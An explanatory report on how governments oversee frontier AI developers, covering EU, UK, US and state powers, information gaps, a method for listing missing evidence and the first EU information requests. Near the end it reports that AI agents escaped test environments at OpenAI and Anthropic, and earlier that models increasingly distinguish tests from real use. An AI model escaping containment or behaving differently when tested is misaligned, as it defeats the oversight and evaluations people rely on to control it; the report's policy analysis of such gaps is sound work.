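# Information gaps in government oversight of frontier AI

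## What supervisors must judge and who holds the evidence

In government oversight of frontier AI, public bodies judge what dangers frontier models pose and decide how to respond. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering legal questions and planning a trip. Because the set of most capable models keeps changing, laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The companies that train these models are called developers, or "providers" in EU law. A supervisor is any public body that judges the risks, such as an AI office or a central bank.

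The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, covers three kinds of risk: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, up to and including the loss of human control over a system; and the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs. To judge these risks, a supervisor has to know what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, where it is running and what has already gone wrong. Developers hold most of this information. An information-gap assessment sets out what a supervisor needs to know, how much of that it can obtain and how far it can trust what it gets.

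### From training to release

A frontier model exists for months before the public sees it. Developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other material. The model then learns general patterns from that material in pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which developers refine in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specifications.

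Developers then build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to GPT-5. The difference matters to anyone reading test results, because the bare model can behave differently from the filtered product.

The developer's own staff may then start using the system. This internal use may begin long before release, and the system may never be released. External use is use by customers, the public or selected partners.

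| Stage | Evidence it produces | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Records of sources, licences and filtering | Little, since companies usually limit what they disclose |
| Pre-training | Number of chips, running time, total compute | Estimates, unless the developer publishes a figure |
| Post-training | Test results, safety problems found on the way | What the developer chooses to publish or share |
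| Internal use | Logs of what the model did, for whom and with what access | Very little |
| External use | Usage records, complaints, incidents | The product itself, which anyone with access can test; the usage records stay with the developer |

Outsiders can do little more with a closed model than ask it questions and study the answers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, which lets anyone with enough hardware study the model directly. But nobody can recall the model after that, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

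A sceptical scientist also cannot simply repeat the training to check, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. In most sciences a rival laboratory can replicate a doubtful result, but here only other developers have the means to do so.

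### Two meanings of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" means different things in AI law and in banking. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies it to general-purpose models whose high-impact capabilities pose "risks of large-scale harm", as quoted by Bengio and colleagues. In finance, it means a threat to the whole financial system, such as when one bank's failure causes others to fail.

A model that gives a small group real help in making a pathogen poses a systemic risk in the EU sense, even if banks are unaffected. A central bank would call it systemic if dozens of banks relied on the same model to decide when to sell and its outputs led them all to sell on the same morning, even if the model had no high-impact capabilities. A supervisor judging the first risk needs evidence of the model's most dangerous capabilities, while one judging the second needs to know how many institutions rely on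 the model and for which decisions.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in a third sense, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy. Anyone comparing two official documents on systemic risk therefore has to check how each defines the term.

### Who supervises, and by what right

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal basis for oversight. Under the AI Act, the Commission can act through the Office to demand documents from a provider, conduct its own evaluation of a model and impose fines.

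California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act provides for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws are binding, but they rely mainly on documents that developers write (the section on reporting duties covers what these must contain).

Financial supervisors have the strongest powers, but over financial firms rather than AI developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how they can demand virtually any document from a bank, sit in on its internal meetings and question its staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors can mostly use these powers only on the firms they regulate. A central bank can ask a bank how it uses a model,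 but the bank's answer is limited by what its supplier has told it.

The UK AI Security Institute has a strong technical reputation but no power to compel anyone. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and events in the autumn of 2026 showed that this access is not guaranteed. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. The Institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But Narayan conceded that a country which relies on other people's technology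 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The second is "Lack of statutory powers for model access". Others include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of any duty to report incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a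 new regulator with legal powers, separate from the Institute, and the Institute would continue to supply technical evidence.

The government's own plans are more modest. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government's October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

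In the US federal government, the job falls to a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Companies share information with the centre voluntarily. In August 2026 the White House settled a framework for testing frontier models, also voluntary, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had not published it.

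The centre is also poorly funded. An Associated Press story of November 2026, which ran as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence of either so far, but outsiders would struggle to notice softened findings while the centre isn't publishing its research.

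The British and US federal bodies that know how to test frontier models do so only when developers invite them. That access can end, and events in September showed that a third party may have a say in whether it does.

### Information asymmetry

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows things that the other side needs and cannot easily find out. Every regulator faces some of it, and some have worked hard to reduce it. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep offices at the power plants they oversee, so they can go and look at a pump if a written report on it seems odd, whereas AI supervisors rely mostly on what developers send them.

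Developers can withhold information that matters a great deal to a supervisor. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders often do not: which data went into training, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Experiments suggest that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biology, so a supervisor who cannot learn what a developer filtered out lacks a basic fact about how dangerous the model is likely to be. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold such information, including trade secrets and security. But withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

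To narrow the gap, Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, points to a style of regulation that gives officials both powers to gather information and wide discretion in how to use them. The two belong together because a company can learn to satisfy a fixed form but has a much harder time preparing for an unexpected question.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills's work and warns that the nuclear comparison has limits. An on-site office makes sense at a nuclear plant, where the danger lies in physical equipment. At an AI company most of the evidence is digital, so access to logs, test records and staff matters more than an office in the building. Nuclear engineers also have an agreed measure of risk, the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core, and no equivalent exists for frontier models. Even bank supervisors with sweeping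 powers depend on banks to select and organise what they see, because there is too much information to review in full. Legal access would reduce the information asymmetry between AI companies and their supervisors but would not eliminate it.

Developers also lack some of the information that supervisors need. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation GovAI, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what AI can do now, including whether it makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. Developers do not know that for certain either. They cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes the developer's own results harder to trust. A reporting law can only give supervisors information that developers already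 have. For each gap, it is therefore worth asking early on whether the developer has the answer, because supervisors need access if it does and new research if it doesn't.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, already urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI. They predicted that without it the information asymmetry would widen, deployments would surprise officials, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. They proposed that governments test products on the market and track published research, without seeking privileged access to companies' internal work. That now looks too narrow. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Testing products on the market will not reveal what those systems can do.

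### The evidence dilemma

A supervisor who lacks evidence must still decide whether to act or wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to real dangers.

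In 2025 several developers could not rule out, on the basis of their tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. The decision may have been sensible, but the companies relied on evidence they had largely produced themselves, and they also chose how much doubt was acceptable. The House of Commons committee objects most to companies making that choice. It wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risks society should accept.

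The dilemma is most acute for rules that forbid something. A mistaken ban on a useful model does serious damage, and so does a mistaken release, especially of open weights. A mistaken duty to hand over information does less. It takes up staff time and may put trade secrets at risk, but a legislature can trim it later without having lost much. Waiting also helps only if the evidence will reach whoever is waiting, a condition that the usual statement of the dilemma leaves out. Some evidence will reach them as harms come to light or independent researchers publish. But the records of a training run or of a model's internal use stay with the developer until it offers them or the law requires them.

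## Deciding what to ask and listing what is missing

A supervisor has to ask a developer for specific records. If the request is for "all relevant information", the developer decides what is relevant, and nobody can tell afterwards whether anything is missing. A gap assessment avoids this by starting from a decision and identifying the records that could change it.

### From a decision to a list of gaps

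Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives attackers little help in breaking into computer networks. A supervisor would go through five steps.

1. Name the decision and its deadline. Here the supervisor must decide by June whether to accept the claim or run its own tests.
2. Write down the questions whose answers could change that decision. How far does the model get in an attack without human help? How hard did the testers push it? Did they test the version that customers use? The model's carbon emissions may matter too, but no answer about them would change this decision.
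3. Turn each question into data items, specific enough that two people would agree on whether they had received them. "How far does the model get?" becomes a success rate on a named set of tasks, with the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.
4. Record who holds each item, which date and model version it refers to, and who has checked it and how.
5. Mark the gaps. An item may be missing altogether, but it may also be out of date, or current and unchecked.

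Whittlestone and Clark advise governments to work out what they need to measure before they look for tools to measure it. This guards against starting at the third step, with whatever data are easy to get. They also distinguish measurement from monitoring, which is repeating a measurement over time to detect changes. An assessment of a frontier model needs repeating because the model may change within months.

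The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for the US Congress, recommends a similar order in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026): choose the outcome of interest, pick indicators, analyse the data and then develop policy options. GAO built this framework to compare countries' competitiveness in AI, so most of its indicators are of little use for judging risk, but the order still applies. The framework's distinction between "drivers", which help to cause an outcome, and "signals", which show progress towards it, also applies. In a risk assessment, a jump in training compute would be a driver and a rise in AI-assisted break-ins would be a signal, so a supervisor who tracked only signals would learn of a danger after it had arrived.

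### How financial authorities monitor AI

Financial authorities have already tried something like this on a large scale. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines how financial authorities track the use of AI by banks, insurers and other firms. The Board coordinates national authorities but cannot impose rules on them.

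The Board began with dangers it had identified a year earlier. Firms might depend on a few outside suppliers, make similar trades because they use similar models, or use models they poorly understand or control. AI might also help attackers. In early 2025 the Board asked its members how they monitored these dangers and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It also used interviews, public data and meetings with financial firms, academics and AI suppliers.

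The Board then proposed indicators for each danger. Direct indicators measure the thing itself, such as the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier. Proxy indicators stand in for something that authorities cannot measure or have not measured, and they can mislead. For example, AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks levelled off over three years, while a US Census Bureau survey showed a sharp rise in lenders' use of AI in 2025. Both may be right, since the two series cover different firms, but someone who followed only the patents might have concluded that adoption had stalled.

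The Board found no direct indicators of firms trading alike. It suggests counting how many firms use the same pre-trained model, and it cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. Authorities have made the most progress on dependence on suppliers, but they still know more about which firms use which services than about what would happen if a service failed.

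| What authorities need to judge | Example of an indicator | What the Board found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Many authorities ask about this in surveys |
| Criticality, or how much damage a failure would do | Registers of critical AI services | Few authorities assess it, and they tend to rely on firms' own ratings |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier | Several authorities look at which suppliers firms use most |
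| Substitutability | Cost and time needed to switch supplier | Little sign that authorities assess it in depth |

In a 2024 British survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, third parties had implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. These are useful measures of dependence. The firms also rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, but the reliability of that figure depends on their own judgement of what matters.

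The lack of common definitions does as much harm as the lack of data. Some authorities use the definition of AI from the EU's AI Act or from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, some have their own, and a few have none. Two banks that buy and adapt the same model may also classify it differently, one as "third-party" and the other as "internally developed", so adding up their answers would give a precise total with no clear meaning.

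The data also go out of date quickly. Fewer than half of the respondents collect them every year, and none do so more often. Most of the collections are voluntary, so firms with something awkward to report may not take part. The surveys also generally leave out the AI suppliers, many of which fall outside financial regulation.

Some authorities want to cut their surveys to a few valuable questions, and one credited its very high response rate to simple questions. But the Financial Stability Board warns that surveys may be too shallow to establish which services are critical. A supervisor may need to use a short survey to find the heavy users, then send detailed questions only to those firms.

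### Scoring what companies publish

Another method is to fix the questions in advance and check whether companies have published the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 13 developers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover what goes into building a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release.

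Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and the information they clarified, corrected or added raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter. Individual cases provide firmer evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

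Companies scored worst on topics that matter to a risk supervisor, earning on average 26% of the points for compute and 25% for usage data. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for compute. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most of it.

For a gap assessment, the results are limited because they cover only public knowledge. A supervisor may know more, as Wan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires little disclosure to the public. The scores are also becoming dated. They cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, but by October 2026 British government testers were working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The definitions are less dated. *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 study of what developers disclose about pre-training, still used 24 of the index's indicators.

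A published item may also be unchecked. IBM said it had spent about $10 million building its Granite 3 8B model, and it earned the point because the figure was public and specific. The scoring does not involve an audit of IBM's accounts. Publication gives rivals, journalists and former employees a chance to contradict a company, which a confidential report does not, but only someone with access to the evidence can verify the figure.

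A company can even earn a point without providing any data. If a developer trains its model on rented computers, the owner of the computers may be the only one who knows how much energy they used. The team generally awards the point if the developer says so and names the owner. That is reasonable in a test of openness, but a supervisor would still have to record the energy figure as missing.

An accurate test score can also mislead, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

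The index also shows how easily an assessor can overlook available information and record it as missing. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their human researchers. On average, the agent missed information the humans had found on eight indicators per company, but found information they had overlooked on 13. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings. Before marking an item as unavailable, a supervisor should have two people search for it separately and then ask the developer.

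A fixed list makes companies easy to compare, but it can't reveal gaps in subjects it leaves out. A company could satisfy all 100 indicators without disclosing which unreleased models its staff are using, what those models may do without approval, or how much of the company's research the models carry out.

### Fifteen items for the European AI Office

The European AI Office makes a good test case because it has strong legal powers. When a provider gives its account of a model that the AI Act classes as having systemic risk, the Office has to decide whether to accept that account, demand more documents, or evaluate the model itself. California, which relies mainly on developers' own documents, is the comparison. If both lack a piece of information, stronger legal powers alone may not be enough to obtain it. If only California lacks it, the difference in law is the more likely cause.

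| Group | Item | What the supervisor needs to receive | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Total FLOP for a named model, and how the developer counted them | Developer |
| Compute | Hardware and site | Type and number of chips, running time and location | Developer, and the data centre's owner if that is another company |
| Compute | Compute spent after initial training | FLOP used in post-training, counted separately | Developer |
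| Capabilities | Dangerous-capability results | Scores on named tests in fields such as cyberattack and biology | Developer, and any outside testers |
| Capabilities | Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget behind each score | Whoever ran the test |
| Capabilities | Results on the latest version | The same tests, repeated on the version now in use | Developer, if it has repeated them |
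| Internal use | Models running | All models in use by staff, including unreleased ones, with start dates | Developer |
| Internal use | Permissions | What each model can do without a person's approval, such as running code or changing other systems | Developer |
| Internal use | Share of research done by AI | A percentage, with a definition of the work and of what counts as done by AI | Developer, if it measures this |
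| External use | Users and sectors | Numbers of users by sector and country | Developer for its direct customers, resellers for theirs |
| External use | Detected misuse | Number and type of cases, and how the developer looked for them | Developer, though possibly nobody for models with published weights |
| External use | Dependence of critical services | Which hospitals, banks and utilities rely on the model, for what, and how fast they could switch | The services themselves and their suppliers |
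| Incidents | What happened | A dated account of each incident or near miss | Developer, and those affected |
| Incidents | Logs | The original records of what the model did | Developer, and sometimes the owner of an affected system |
| Incidents | Corrective action | What the developer changed, and evidence that the change worked | Developer |

The compute items help establish which legal rules apply to a model. The capability items cover the most dangerous things a model could do. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, has its own row because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

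The latest version needs its own row too, because developers keep changing models after release, and a test from launch day may describe a model that few people still use. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclosed about their models after release. On average they earned 44.4% of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 62.2%. The study also looked at seven companies that host models for others, and their main failing was incomplete disclosure of changes such as quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run.

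The internal items matter because a model can cause harm before release, when outsiders may not know that it exists. External use determines how many people a failure would affect, and incidents show whether the earlier judgements were right.

Even a fully cooperative developer could not fill in every row on external use. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the transparency index, said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models about how much the models are used and for what. The row on critical services applies the concern behind the Financial Stability Board's work on suppliers to sectors beyond finance. No single developer can fill it in, because a hospital, for example, may use a model through two or three intermediaries.

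The list leaves out training data and the protection of model weights against theft. A supervisor investigating copyright or espionage would ask about them first. Including them here would make the assessment more complete, but it would also take longer, and some answers would be out of date before it was finished.

### Four classes of evidence

Each item receives one of four grades, according to where the supervisor's evidence comes from. Results on dangerous capabilities illustrate all four.

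| Evidence class | Example |
|---|---|
| Not available | The developer has run no tests in the field, or has run them and won't share the results |
| Reported by the developer only | The developer sends its scores, and nobody else has repeated the tests |
| Checked by an outsider through access the developer granted | A government institute repeats the tests on a model that the developer supplied before release |
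| Obtained independently of the developer | A supervisor buys ordinary access to the released product and runs its own tests |

Publishing an item does not raise its grade, so IBM's $10 million remains in the class "reported by the developer only". A review counts as a check only if the outside reviewer repeats the test or inspects the underlying records, rather than just reading the developer's summary. A public institute and a contractor paid by the developer may both have had access but differ in independence, so the assessor should note who paid and who decided what to publish.

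Evidence is harder to grade when the Commission orders a provider to open a model for evaluation, because the provider has not exactly granted access. It still belongs with checks through granted access, since the evaluators depend on the provider to hand over the right model and describe its settings accurately, but with a note that the provider can't simply withdraw the access.

The grades describe where evidence comes from and are a weak guide to its accuracy. An outside estimate of training compute may be several times too high or too low even when the developer's own figure is exact. The outside estimate is still useful because it can expose a large misstatement in the developer's figure, so a supervisor should keep both.

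The date of the evidence needs a separate entry, because an outsider may have checked a result thoroughly but on a version the developer has since replaced. If an item is unavailable, the assessor should note whether the developer has withheld it or doesn't have it either.

### How vague items hide gaps

All of this depends on how the assessor words the items. Suppose the assessment had a single row called "compute". Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed who provided their computers, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. The row would have looked mostly full even though the figure that laws rely on was missing for 11 companies.

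IBM's spending on Granite 3 8B shows why post-training needs a separate row. The company attributed $4 million of the $10 million total to data processing, $2 million to searching for good training settings, $2 million to the final pre-training run and $2 million to post-training and related experiments. If a supervisor asked only for "the cost of training", the company could truthfully answer $2 million, $4 million or $10 million. Granite 3 8B is a small model, and the proportions may be very different for frontier models, but the question would be just as ambiguous.

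Wan and colleagues had this problem in their own earlier editions, which awarded a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. They found that companies could earn the point with phrases as broad as "text generation". For the 2025 edition, they asked each developer to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pre-training, and seven of the 13 companies provided a list.

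A supervisor can test the wording of a question by imagining the least helpful truthful answer. A developer can answer "Do you monitor for misuse?" with a plain yes. "How many accounts did you close for attempted cyberattacks between January and March, and what share of traffic did you examine?" is harder to answer without giving useful information. The supervisor needs to know the share of traffic because a developer that examined very little would also have found very little misuse.

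Precision can go too far, however. An assessor who split each row of the table into five would count many more gaps without learning anything new about the developer. Because the number of gaps depends partly on how the assessor divides the subject, assessors should settle the wording before anyone looks at the evidence and publish each count with the list of gaps.

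## What developers are already required to report

Before sending a developer questions, a supervisor should check what the law already requires the company to report. The EU's AI Act has imposed reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has done so since January 2026, and most of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The three laws cover different companies. Most of their duties require a developer to describe its own work, and few require it to provide the underlying records.

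### Which models and companies the laws cover

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. That risk comes from high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

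The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces from an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training in place of a FLOP count, so a developer can't avoid designation just by withholding its compute figure.

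A compute threshold also goes out of date as more companies pass it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update the threshold or find another test. The consolidated law of July 2026 still has the same threshold. If the estimates are right, the AI Office will have to spread its attention over many models that are no longer near the frontier.

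California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. Most of the duties they impose apply only to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Suppose a start-up with revenue of $50 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in the EU and California. In the EU it has much the same duties as Google, although the Code allows small companies simpler ways to comply. In California it has to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't need to publish a safety framework. If it had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only the EU's duties would apply.

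### What the AI Office receives without asking

In the EU, developers must first notify the Commission that a model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second part matters more because it lets the Commission learn of a model while it is still in training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory notes, points out that developers allocate computing power well before a training run. They therefore often know in advance that a model will pass the threshold.

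The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. In it, the developer may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but only after learning about the model another way. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

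Most of the remaining detail comes through the Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but can meet them in their own way, which makes their evidence harder to compare.

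Signatories prepare two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risk across all its models. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The Framework divides each risk into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Supervisors rarely get such forecasts from the companies themselves, which are best placed to make them but also have an interest in how they look.

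The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the report to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, and it must explain how they identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. Under the Code, the report also describes the model, gives the company's reasons for releasing it, and includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. It explains how the company ran and scored each test and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability (the elicitation effort on the worked list of fifteen).

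The Code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would be enough for an experienced reader to tell whether a cyberattack test was realistic and whether the scoring made sense. But they would not be enough to check a reported success rate of, say, 12% across 400 runs.

The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, and EU confidentiality rules protect it. The public gets a summary at most. Companies can be franker in a confidential document, but independent researchers, who might notice a weak test, never see the full version. Release triggers the report, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never have one.

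Signatories also keep technical documentation on each model and, under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Act requires this documentation to cover the compute used in training and the training time. So every covered developer should already have written records of two of the compute items on the worked list, at least in part, and the Office only has to request them.

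The rules are not yet enforceable for older models. They became enforceable after one year for new models but take two years for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the market before the rules began in August 2025, so the Commission can't enforce them for these models until August 2027.

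### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It calls informal technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

The European Commission's first formal power under the EU AI Act is to demand information. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The provider has to answer. The request must state the information required, the purpose and the deadline.

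A supervisor's requests for information are tied to compliance, which limits what it can ask. If it asked how many hospitals depend on a model, the developer could object that the answer has little to do with its obligations. The supervisor could more easily justify asking how the developer monitors its model after release, because the Act requires such monitoring.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including source code.

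The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even through negligence.

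The threat of a fine gives developers a strong reason to be careful, so a formal reply is probably more trustworthy than a blog post. It still belongs in the class "reported by the developer only". The Commission can punish a false figure only after discovering that it is false, which requires evidence from another source.

The European Commission has begun to build other sources of information. In September 2026 it was working on its own secure test environments so that it would not rely solely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Heise. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, who will help with testing. The AI Office also opened a secure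 channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Both could bring in information that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, but only if people come forward.

Understaffing is harder to fix. A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Code's lead drafters had earlier complained that the staff spent their time on urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. An office in that position may have the right to demand extensive test records but no staff free to read them.

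### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office first used its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

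One set of requests went to leading developers and covered safety, security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients or their countries (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request for some AI systems under the Office's supervision. But Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to reply, whatever the request is titled.

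The Commission asked more questions after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. On 6 November it sent them further questions, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

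According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

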